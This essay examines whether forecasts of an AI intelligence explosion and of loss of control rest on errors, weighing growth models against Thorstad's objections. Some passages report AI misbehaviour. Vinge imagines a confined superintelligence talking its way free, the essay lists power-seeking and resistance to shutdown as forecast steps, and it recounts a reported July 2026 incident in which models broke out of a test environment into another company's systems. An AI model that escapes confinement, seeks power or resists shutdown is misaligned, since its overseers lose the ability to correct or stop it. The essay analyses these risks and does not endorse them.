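# Do Forecasts of an AI Intelligence Explosion and Loss of Control Rest on Errors?

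## The two forecasts and the steps each one needs

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster and far surpass human ability. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their wishes. Some forecasters expect both, and a number of them think human extinction could follow. Their critics reply that each forecast depends on several steps, and that nobody has given a good argument for at least one step in each.

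For decades this was mostly a dispute among philosophers, science-fiction writers and a few computer scientists. In 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies joined in, mostly by talking about the "singularity", the break in human history that an intelligence explosion would cause. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference in May by saying humanity was at "the foothills of the singularity". Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said on a podcast in July, "We're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). On November 22, two days after an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made together with the company's AI, Claude, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed the world to the singularity, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and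 SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reported. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips behind the AI boom, rejects the idea. "It is made up that there's going to be a singularity," he says in Entrepreneur's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Hype Is Fueling Fear*, and Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) quotes him calling talk of humanity's end "complete nonsense".

These men disagree less than the quotations suggest, because they mean different things by "singularity". In Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, Hassabis says he interprets the word to mean "the era that we're in". Altman means a gradual change, which he described in his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", according to Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026). Musk's post gave no definition. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist,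 replied to it by pointing out that AI still cannot drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours. The Riemann proof is very strong evidence about AI's ability in mathematics, and LeCun's example is some evidence about its physical skills. Neither settles whether AI is now speeding up its own development, which an intelligence explosion depends on. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that none of the company heads has defined the term. Judging by these remarks, Hassabis came closest, but his definition is so broad that hardly anyone could deny it.

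The argument matters for policy. Huang wants Washington to stop letting "science fiction" shape its AI policy. Others want governments and laboratories to "pace the frontier", or deliberately slow AI progress so that safety research can catch up. Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, argued in November 2026 that pacing would do little against a real explosion, because halving the speed of progress might move the date from 2032 to 2037. Whether that delay is worth having depends on what people could do with the extra five years, which in turn depends on how hard AI is to control.

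### The explosion forecast

The argument took its standard form in the mid-1960s. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Good called this first machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

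In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge told a NASA symposium that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. For the runaway, he offered an analogy to the gap between animals and people. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection works, whereas people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds that ran such experiments faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and us, and would build their own successors on ever shorter time scales.

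Taken apart, the forecast needs four things to be true:

1. AI can do the work of AI research.
2. Its work makes AI progress faster than human researchers alone could.
3. The faster progress produces AI that is better still at research, which speeds progress again.
4. This loop runs on until AI is far beyond people, instead of fading after a few rounds.

Good's definition covers the ability to do research, since a machine that beats everyone at everything also beats them at designing machines. But he doesn't specify how much better each new machine would be. If each improvement is half the size of the last, the total gain is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 2. The machines would then keep getting better forever without passing a ceiling that might be only a little above the first machine. Good's "unquestionably" is therefore too strong. Smith frames the question in terms of research, where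 the outcome depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

Some objections address a narrower claim than Good's. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, object that a language model cannot make itself smarter while it runs, because its internal parameters stay fixed once training ends. That is true of the systems they describe, but the loop only requires one generation of AI to help design the next. Their stronger point is that a smarter model takes a new training run, with fresh data, tens of thousands of specialist chips and a great deal of energy, and that people still start every such run. If AI cannot speed up the supply of those things, the loop may run no faster than they arrive.

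### Three kinds of growth

"Accelerating progress" can describe very different curves. Linear growth adds the same amount every year, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The three quantities below all start at 1 and reach 2 after a year. Their formulas are 1 + t, 2^t and 1/(1 − t/2), with t in years.

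| Time | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 years | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1.9 years | 2.9 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 2 years | 3 | 4 | infinite |
| 10 years | 11 | 1,024 | no value |

On the hyperbolic curve, the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Mathematicians also call the point where the curve becomes infinite a singularity. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic model of a real process must fail before its end date. A forecaster who uses one assumes that AI will be far more capable than people by the time the model fails.

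In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) calculates that intelligence growing exponentially at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. In a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousandfold increase within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad concludes that exponential growth is often too slow to count as an explosion, and that most authors on the subject have meant something faster.

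Whether growth is "too slow" depends on the standard. A thousandfold rise in intelligence over twenty years would still transform the world, if such a rise is meaningful, but intelligence has no agreed unit. Thorstad is willing to grant that machines can have general intelligence, but asks what "intelligence" means once people claim increases of that size. "Accelerating" is also ambiguous. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, adding more each year than the year before, but its percentage rate stays constant.

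### The loss-of-control forecast

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, treated the explosion and its consequences as separate questions. He thought that an explosion would "clearly" occur once machines could design better machines. Whether it led to Utopia or to extermination would depend, he thought, on how the machines handled the problem. He wrote that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

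Vinge was less hopeful about that aim. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be our tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He also doubted that anyone could confine it. If you were locked in your house by keepers who thought a million times more slowly than you, he argued, then over some years of your own time you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He didn't trust rules built into the machine's mind either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able, and competition would then favor its unrestricted rivals. He thought the physical extinction of humanity was one possible result.

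This forecast needs four steps of its own:

1. AI systems pursue goals.
2. Those goals differ from ours in ways that matter.
3. The pursuit leads the systems to seek power, for instance money, computing resources or protection from shutdown.
4. People fail to notice, or they notice and fail to stop it.

Vinge focuses mainly on why people would fail to stop it. His story of the prisoner assumes that the prisoner wants to get out, and he doesn't explain how a machine would come to want that. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, probably the best-known advocates of this forecast today, have tried to explain this.

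Critics reject different steps of the forecast. Riemer and Peter deny that current systems hold goals at all. They argue that an AI agent's goal is stored outside the model and that software feeds it back in at every cycle. They apply this argument to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In their view, the models were simply solving the test they had been given, and OpenAI's security was to blame. They may well be right about the blame, but where a goal is stored seems to matter less than what a system will do to reach it. A goal that a person typed in can still lead a system to do something that person never wanted, as happened in the break-in.

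Marcus disputes the last step instead. He says people can still "perfectly well shut this stuff off", and that greed is the main thing stopping them. Vinge would have agreed about greed. He thought nobody would halt the technology because every advance in automation brings a military or commercial advantage, so a country that forbids such advances only ensures that someone else gets them first.

A person can hold either forecast without the other. Altman says that the singularity has begun and expects it to be "hugely positive". Someone else might expect steady progress, with no explosion, and still expect people to lose control, though people dispute whether that is plausible. Proof that AI was speeding up AI research would make an explosion more likely, but it would be little evidence of what the resulting systems would pursue. An explosion would, however, make the last step toward loss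 of control more likely, because the faster AI improves, the less time people have to notice a bad goal and correct it.

### Five alleged errors

Critics accuse the forecasters of five kinds of mistake, all of them familiar from forecasts that have nothing to do with AI.

One possible error is an unsupported premise, a claim that the forecast needs but that nobody has given adequate reason to believe. Suppose a couple opening a café predict a profit in their first year because half of all new customers will come back every week. That may happen, but the couple have never looked at another café's books. Thorstad makes this criticism when he writes of "undersupported growth assumptions". If he is right, there is one less reason to expect an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't follow that growth will stop.

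A forecaster can also extend a trend too far. A baby that doubles its birth weight in five months would weigh about 14 tonnes on its fifth birthday if it kept growing at that pace. Thorstad's example is human population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which continued hyperbolic growth made the population infinite by 2026. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites shows the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. The early acceleration was real, but the extrapolation lacked a reason for it to continue.

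Using a word in two senses is harder to catch. For example, an economist predicts a recession, meaning two quarters of shrinking output, and readers prepare for mass unemployment. "Singularity" has been ambiguous since John von Neumann used it in the 1950s. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, not superhuman minds. "We are in the singularity" could be true in Hassabis's sense without implying anything about a runaway. Riemer and Peter object to "surpass" on similar grounds, because it implies that people and machines can be ranked on a single scale, when AI far exceeds us at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Their objection is a fair warning about the word "superintelligence", but it weakens the opening steps of the explosion forecast less, because those steps require only skill at AI research.

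People can also neglect how probabilities multiply. A traveler who must catch four trains, with a 90 percent chance of catching each, has only about a 66 percent chance of completing the journey (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Someone who thinks each train is likely to be caught can easily overestimate the chance of arriving. Critics suspect that people make the same mistake when they find each step toward catastrophe plausible and then treat catastrophe as the expected outcome. But the multiplication is correct only if each figure is the chance of catching that train given that the traveler caught the earlier ones. If the trains tend to run well or badly together, catching the first makes catching the rest more likely, and 66 percent is too low.

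The last charge is that no observation could refute the theory. A pundit who predicts a stock-market crash "sooner or later" can read rising prices as a bubble and falling prices as the start of the crash. Bostrom has compared entering the singularity to crossing the edge of a black hole, where whoever falls in notices no change. If so, people living through the singularity could not tell that it had begun, and it is hard to see what would count against a claim that it had. Vinge's forecast is easier to refute because he gave dates and described what we would see if he was wrong. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work, leaving very powerful machines but no runaway. Marcus's opposing prediction, that no singularity will happen this decade, can also be refuted.

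## The case that an intelligence explosion is likely

Good never said how much better each new machine would be than the one that built it. Later defenders of the intelligence explosion argument have mostly tried to fill that gap. Their early arguments were about intelligence in the abstract, while the recent ones are largely about how much research a company's computers could do.

### From each machine to the next

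In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ surpasses the most intelligent person by as much as that person surpasses a mouse. He argues that we will reach AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, unless a "defeater" intervenes. A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

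Chalmers argues for the first two levels at some length. Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, should eventually manage it too. And whatever method produces the first AI will probably be one that we can go on improving, as programmers do with nearly every program. (Not every method is like that. Human reproduction makes intelligent beings, but, as he points out, better sex wouldn't give us babies who are geniuses.)

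For the third level, suppose people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves, and that this makes it 10 percent better at designing machines. It can then build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than itself, which can do the same. After 49 rounds, the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first one.

This induction rests on what Chalmers calls the "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument and accepts that it could fail. The gains might shrink from round to round, say from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, so that the machines' intelligence levels off.

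The argument also works with a weaker thesis. Proportionality only has to hold for as many rounds as it takes to reach superintelligence, and only for some type of machine that we can build. It could also apply to programming ability instead of intelligence, provided that better programmers can build even better programmers and that programming ability correlates with other abilities people care about. Someone who thinks it makes no sense to rank minds on a single scale can therefore still accept the argument.

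Chalmers supports the thesis mainly with an example. He considers the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person relatively small, yet it was the difference between designing a computer and designing "nothing of importance". He thinks a 10 percent gain would, if anything, lead to a next gain well above 10 percent. The example is good evidence that a small advantage can matter enormously, but it shows only a single jump. The induction needs a comparable jump in every round, even after earlier machines have made the easiest improvements, and Thorstad attacks it on this point. Chalmers claims only a prima facie case, and he thinks the most likely obstacle is that people or machines will choose not to build the next system.

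He treats a second argument separately because it requires no gain in intelligence. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made it in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in a 1996 article. Yudkowsky assumed that computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once AIs do that work, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, which makes the growth hyperbolic. Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete, but the idea that machines could transform research by being fast, even if they are no cleverer than we are, has become central to the current case.

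### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom turned the question into a ratio in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort each gain requires. Improvement accelerates if optimization power rises faster than recalcitrance.

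Bostrom expected the effort put into improving an AI to rise because a sufficiently able AI would add its own work to its developers' work. Past a point he called the "crossover", the AI would contribute more than everyone else.

Bostrom expected low recalcitrance because AI might reach the human level with large sources of improvement still unused. A project might be held up for years by one missing insight while everything else was in place, so its performance would leap once somebody found it. A machine that could read as well as a person could quickly absorb much of what people have written. Developers could also run the same program on more or faster computers, which might already exist in large numbers. Bostrom had no measurements of recalcitrance, so he could argue only that these sources of rapid improvement were plausible.

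He nevertheless reached a strong conclusion. As Thorstad reports, Bostrom counts a takeoff that lasts minutes, hours or days as fast and one that lasts months or years as moderate, and he thinks it highly likely that we will get one or the other. His illustrative model, which reaches infinity at 18 months, belongs to the moderate kind. The following equation closely reproduces its curve:

dI/dt = k × I × (1 + I)

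Here I is the system's intelligence, which starts at 1, t is time in months, and k is about 0.0385. Inside the bracket, the 1 stands for human effort and the I for the system's own. The I in front of the bracket represents falling recalcitrance, meaning that once the system is twice as intelligent, each further unit of intelligence takes half as much effort.

With human effort alone, the system would double in 18 months, but once its own effort is included, the curve reaches infinity in the same time. This result depends heavily on falling recalcitrance, the premise that Bostrom could support least. If recalcitrance stayed at its starting value, the I in front of the bracket would disappear, and a thousandfold gain would take more than 13 years, even with the system working on itself.

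The infinity itself is less of a problem, because the model can be useful without it. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that a hyperbolic curve might fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of ability.

### Researchers that a company can copy

The current version of the case can start from an AI that is only as good as today's human researchers. Progress would accelerate because a company can copy software and run it fast. An early statement of this argument appears in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI. He imagined a leading laboratory replacing its few hundred researchers with more than 100,000 times as many automated ones, all working day and night at ten or more times human speed. He estimated that better algorithms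 were then making AI training and use about three times as efficient every year. He thought automated researchers could deliver a 100,000-fold gain in a single year, or about ten years of progress at the old rate.

This assumes that AI can do the research. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball predicts that each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands. He says that to believe this, a reader must accept that AI research consists largely of jobs like speeding up software and designing experiments, that much of this work comes down to software engineering, and that AI models are close to a high level of human skill. The reader must also believe that the laboratories are serious about automating research and truthful about how much of their code AI already writes.

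In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, collects public evidence on the first three of these. On a standard test of real programming problems, the best score rose from about 2 percent in late 2023 to 93.9 percent. In 2022, AI could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person about 30 seconds, and by early 2026 it could do the same for tasks that take about 12 hours. Anthropic also tests how much its models can speed up a small AI training program. A person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. AI did worse at further training a small model for particular tests, achieving about half the improvement that human experts had.

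Clark thinks AI research is mostly unglamorous engineering. People make a working system larger, fix what breaks, and make it larger again. Ideas as big as the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, are rare. He is convinced that AI can automate a great deal of the engineering, perhaps all of it, but is unsure how much of the remaining research it can do.

From this, Clark estimates a chance of about 60 percent that a leading AI model will be able to train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, and 30 percent for 2027. These estimates cover only the automation, though people sometimes treat such numbers as forecasts of an explosion. Someone who accepts the 60 percent figure and thinks there is an even chance that an explosion would follow should put the chance of an explosion by this route at 30 percent. The explosion might start after 2028.

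### The argument from mathematics

Clark gave the lower figure for 2027 because AI had not yet had the kind of original insight that changes a field. His examples from mathematics, in May 2026, were modest. A team had tried one of Google's Gemini models on around 700 open problems and obtained 13 solutions, one of which the team found mildly interesting. By October, OpenAI's AI had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize.

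The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is about to go the same way as mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he recalls that early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030 and thought it could come as early as 2027. He notes that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad two years later.

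Patel's explanation is that where a computer can check the answers, developers can have an AI practice through thousands of rounds of trial and error, and within a few years it goes from worse than most people to better than the best. He argues that much of AI research also has checkable answers, because a laboratory can measure whether a new method makes training more efficient or a model more capable. Ord has objected that AI proves theorems but shows very little sign of asking deep new questions. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because AI companies mainly want to know what works, while mathematicians often want a proof only as a means to understanding. He therefore thinks that grinding through thousands of narrow questions would be far more useful to AI companies than to mathematicians.

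In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, Patel estimates that each automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because today's AI already works at about ten times human speed and an automated researcher would also work nights and weekends. The arithmetic is about right. A week has 168 hours, so an AI working nonstop at ten times human speed would do 42 times the work of someone with a 40-hour week, and 50 times the work of someone who works about 34 hours.

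Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, says the hard part is choosing the measure, since an AI can learn to score well on a bad measure without improving in the way anyone wanted. Patel responds in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) and suggests measures that are harder to cheat, such as how well a model predicts text it never saw in training and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, of why the first stage of language-model training improved between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the gain than better model designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially, and Patel thinks automated researchers could do both.

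Patel also replies that an AI skilled at one narrow job could produce an AI that is good at everything, because methods developed for one task can work on others. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also works for images. They first developed "reasoning" models on school mathematics and simple programs, and the same methods then helped in many other fields. He therefore expects that AI with a special talent for AI research would compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year.

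The comparison with mathematics makes it considerably more plausible that AI will soon be able to do AI research, but it gives less support to the one-year figure. Testing a new training method requires training a model, which takes much more computing power than checking a formal proof, and laboratories have a limited number of chips. Fifty times as much work would bring fifty times as much progress only if laboratories could run experiments fast enough to keep up.

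### A more cautious version

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) tries to take such limits into account. Its 22 authors include Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential figures in modern AI. They describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and that workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. They concentrate on software because a company can use an improved program almost at once, while new chip factories take years to build.

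One estimate of the AI research workforce starts with OpenAI, which alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. An AI uses around 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power than today's systems, and that assumption could easily be wrong.

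Whether 20 million extra researchers would help much depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues have estimates from past AI research, which Chalmers and Bostrom lacked, of how much progress additional researchers bring. The central estimates suggest that a fully automated workforce would grow fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty, but the uncertainty is wide enough that it might not. In their calculation, the first doubling of software quality after full automation takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. Within about a year and a half, progress is ten times as fast as today.

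If those doubling times kept shrinking forever, the curve would reach infinity after about 19 months, almost the same date as in Bostrom's model. Chan and colleagues do not predict this. They say that returns must eventually fall because AI will run into physical limits, and that nobody knows how far away those limits are.

The calculation also leaves out every other bottleneck, and the evidence on those is weaker. The limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion if the experiments researchers need must grow in step with the largest training runs, though Chan and colleagues consider it unclear whether they must. Training runs can take three months or more, and there may be limits to how far they can be shortened or avoided. AI companies have also already trained their models on much of the internet, one of the resources Bostrom hoped to find unused, and the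 supply of new text there is on track to be too small after 2028 to sustain even the present pace. In mathematics and programming, AI can now generate its own practice material and check the results, but in a field like biology it might have to wait for slow experiments.

Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek, two of the 22, also worked on a broader model, described in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In this model, discoveries in one field help research in others, and a richer economy funds more research. In their simulation, automating all software research and just 5 percent of research elsewhere produces a mathematical singularity within six years. Tasks that AI cannot yet do don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how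 much they would slow progress.

Chan and colleagues reach a weaker conclusion than Bostrom or Patel do. They say that an explosion is possible, that it could begin soon and that governments should prepare for one, but they give no probability. By September 2026, in their judgment, the productivity gains from automating AI research had not reached the level that would set off an explosion, though the gains from newer systems were probably getting close.

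## The case that its growth claims are unsupported

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* makes the fullest case that nobody has justified the growth an intelligence explosion requires. He disputes only the forecast that once AI comes close to human intelligence, its growth will accelerate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

In a 2022 working paper, Thorstad called these growth assumptions "implausible". In the published version he calls them "undersupported", which criticizes the arguments for an explosion but leaves open whether one will happen. Yet he also writes there that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", and showing that the hypothesis is false takes more than finding gaps in the arguments for it. His objections differ a good deal in which of these two claims they support.

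One of Thorstad's five reasons is the general rule that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The other four concern how research and technology behave. The main philosophical reply is *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought. They argue that evidence from machine learning makes very fast growth plausible, and that a weaker hypothesis than the one Thorstad attacks would be nearly as worrying.

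### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without throwing anything back. People catch the easy fish first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields dropped by 15 percent.

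Thorstad's main example is the computer chip. Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept adding researchers and money, while the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad doesn't think machine researchers would escape this decline. They could cope better with the growing amount of knowledge a researcher has to master, but the easy discoveries would still run out. He argues that even a mild decline in productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

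There is strong evidence that research productivity is declining. But in an intelligence explosion, research effort also grows from round to round, and progress speeds up only if effort grows faster than the work each improvement needs. Suppose AI that is twice as good does twice as much research, and the first doubling takes a year. The table shows how long later doublings take, depending on how much more work each needs than the one before.

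| Doubling | 1.5 times the work | Twice the work | 3 times the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Third | 6.8 months | 12 months | 27 months |
| Fourth | 5.1 months | 12 months | 40.5 months |

Ideas get harder to find in all three columns, but progress slows only in the last, so growing difficulty doesn't by itself imply a slowdown. In a blog post about his paper, Thorstad wrote that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, the pace will steadily slow even when AI does all the research. A commenter pointed out this mistake under *Summary*, an online digest of the paper, and fairly added that the paper itself avoids it.

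Thorstad's chip example can even be used against his argument. Between 1971 and 2014 there was time for 21 or 22 doublings, so an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity means that each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the one before. If each doubling of chip capacity had also doubled the research going into chips, every doubling would have taken only about 57 percent as long as the last. This acceleration didn't happen because chips didn't do research, but the forecast is that AI will.

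*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a more general condition. In its model, the growth rate of AI technology is proportional to

R^λ / A^β

where R is research capacity and A is the level of the technology. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in the technology raises research capacity by e percent. Growth then accelerates if λ × e is greater than β and slows if it is smaller. Thorstad gives good evidence that β is above zero, but to rule out an explosion he would need to show that it is larger than λ × e.

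Davidson calls this an empirical question about how many times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If AI's research effort rises in step with the quality of its software, progress accelerates when the answer is more than once and slows when it is less. Falling research productivity therefore means Good was wrong to say that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it doesn't rule one out.

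### The slowest step

Thorstad next objects that a process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. He borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the remaining tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.

A research project might take ten weeks, nine for programming and analysis and one for training a model. If AI does the programming and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 weeks. Even if AI does them instantly, the project still takes the one week needed for training. Thorstad expects many steps to be hard to speed up. Computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time, so there may not be much left to gain. Better hardware requires mines, factories and a lot of energy, and he finds it implausible that all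 of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

This is Thorstad's most serious objection, because a step that AI could neither speed up nor avoid would limit the acceleration. But the limit in his illustration is very high. Aschenbrenner's forecast of ten years of algorithmic progress in one year, which many readers found wild, needs exactly a tenfold speed-up. Thorstad first says that one bottleneck is enough "to slow growth" and later that it is enough "to halt an intelligence explosion". The arithmetic supports the first claim, but it supports the second only if an explosion means acceleration without end.

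The slow tenth may also shrink, and if it shrinks fast enough, it won't prevent an explosion. Researchers who are short of computing power can run smaller experiments or choose them more carefully, and AI may later do tasks that only people can do today. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models the long-run growth of research capacity as limited by the slower of two rates, the growth of effective computing power (computing power adjusted for more efficient software) and the decline in the share of tasks that only people can do.

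Computing power for experiments may be harder to get around. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that self-improvement will "fizzle" if research labor and computing power are what economists call gross complements, which roughly means that more of one is of little use without more of the other. Extra cooks, for example, are of little use to a restaurant with only one stove. If AI research is like that, Thorstad is right about an explosion driven by software alone, however clever the automated researchers are. But he doesn't show that it is, and he can't do so just by arguing that bottlenecks are common in general.

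### Physical limits and the forecast for 2026

The third objection is that finite resources and the laws of physics limit growth. Thorstad again draws on Moore's law. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them into a chip makes the chip harder to cool, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He reports that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade and that most of the others think it has already ended.

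Defenders of the growth claims generally accept that growth has limits. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cite Thorstad and agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is "a strong assumption". They say that growth in finite systems usually slows well before the mathematical singularity and follows an S-shaped curve, but they add that nobody knows when the slowdown would start for AI that does AI research.

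The limits on transistors may also be the wrong ones to look at. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, while better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year over the last decade. These algorithmic gains don't require smaller transistors. They must have limits of their own, but we can learn little about those limits from the width of an atom.

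Thorstad's best evidence that accelerating growth can stop is the 1960 population model of von Foerster and colleagues, whose curve reached infinity on November 13, 2026. The model's mechanism was sensible, because more people can produce more technology, which can support more people, and for a while its predictions were accurate. But a hyperbola that passes through 4 billion in 1975 and reaches infinity in late 2026 should pass 8 billion in about 2001 and 16 billion in about 2014, whereas the world didn't reach 8 billion until 2022.

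Population growth slowed largely because families chose to have fewer children, even as technology made it possible to feed more of them. So a feedback loop can fail long before it reaches a physical limit, and for a reason outside the model. A forecaster who extends a hyperbola should explain why each step in the loop will continue. For AI, one step is that companies keep putting the gains from better AI back into AI research. They have strong commercial reasons to do that, whereas parents were never trying to maximize the world's population. But companies or governments could decide to stop, which Chalmers thought was the most likely obstacle.

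The example is less useful for judging how far growth goes before it slows. In the projection Thorstad cites, population levels off at less than three times its 1975 size. If AI research became a thousand times more productive before leveling off, the curve would still be S-shaped, but the forecasters would have been right about most of what matters.

### More computing power for smaller gains

Thorstad's last growth objection is that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and Thorstad finds it hard to believe that computers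 became 33 million times more intelligent. On this pattern, he argues, hardware would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially, and faster still for intelligence to grow hyperbolically.

Few people would defend the 33 million figure, but whether performance rises in a straight line depends partly on the scale used to measure it. In chess, a player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. A steady gain in Elo points is therefore an exponential gain in the expected ratio of scores, and neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence.

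Thorstad invites opponents to produce a measure that grows exponentially, and says they haven't. According to figures Clark collected, the length of task that AI completes about half the time rose more than a thousandfold between 2022 and early 2026. That measure now meets Thorstad's challenge as he stated it, though task length, like an Elo point, isn't a natural unit of intelligence.

A better reply is that an explosion could begin without any increase in intelligence per machine. Doubling the computing power can double the number of copies of an AI that run at once, even if it doesn't make each copy twice as clever. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume by default in their model that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective computing power. Kirk-Giannini defends this assumption by imagining a machine that duplicates a talented engineer. A laboratory that keeps hiring has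 to settle for weaker candidates, while the copies stay as good as the original and can learn different specialties.

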